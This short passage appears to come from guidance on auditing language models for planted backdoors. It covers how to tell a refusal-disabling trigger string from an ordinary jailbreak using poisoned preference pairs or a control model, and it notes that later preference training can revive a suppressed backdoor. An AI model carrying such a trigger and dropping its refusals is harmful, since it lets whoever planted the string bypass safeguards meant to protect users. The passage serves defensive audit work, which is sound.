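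A string that switches off refusals is a security problem whoever caused it, but it may be an ordinary jailbreak. To show that someone planted it, the auditor needs further evidence, such as poisoned preference pairs that contain the string, or a model trained the same way but without those pairs, on which the string has no effect.

An audit result applies only to the exact weights the auditor tested. Later preference training on poisoned data can revive a backdoor that earlier training had suppressed, so the developer should repeat the tests after each round of training.
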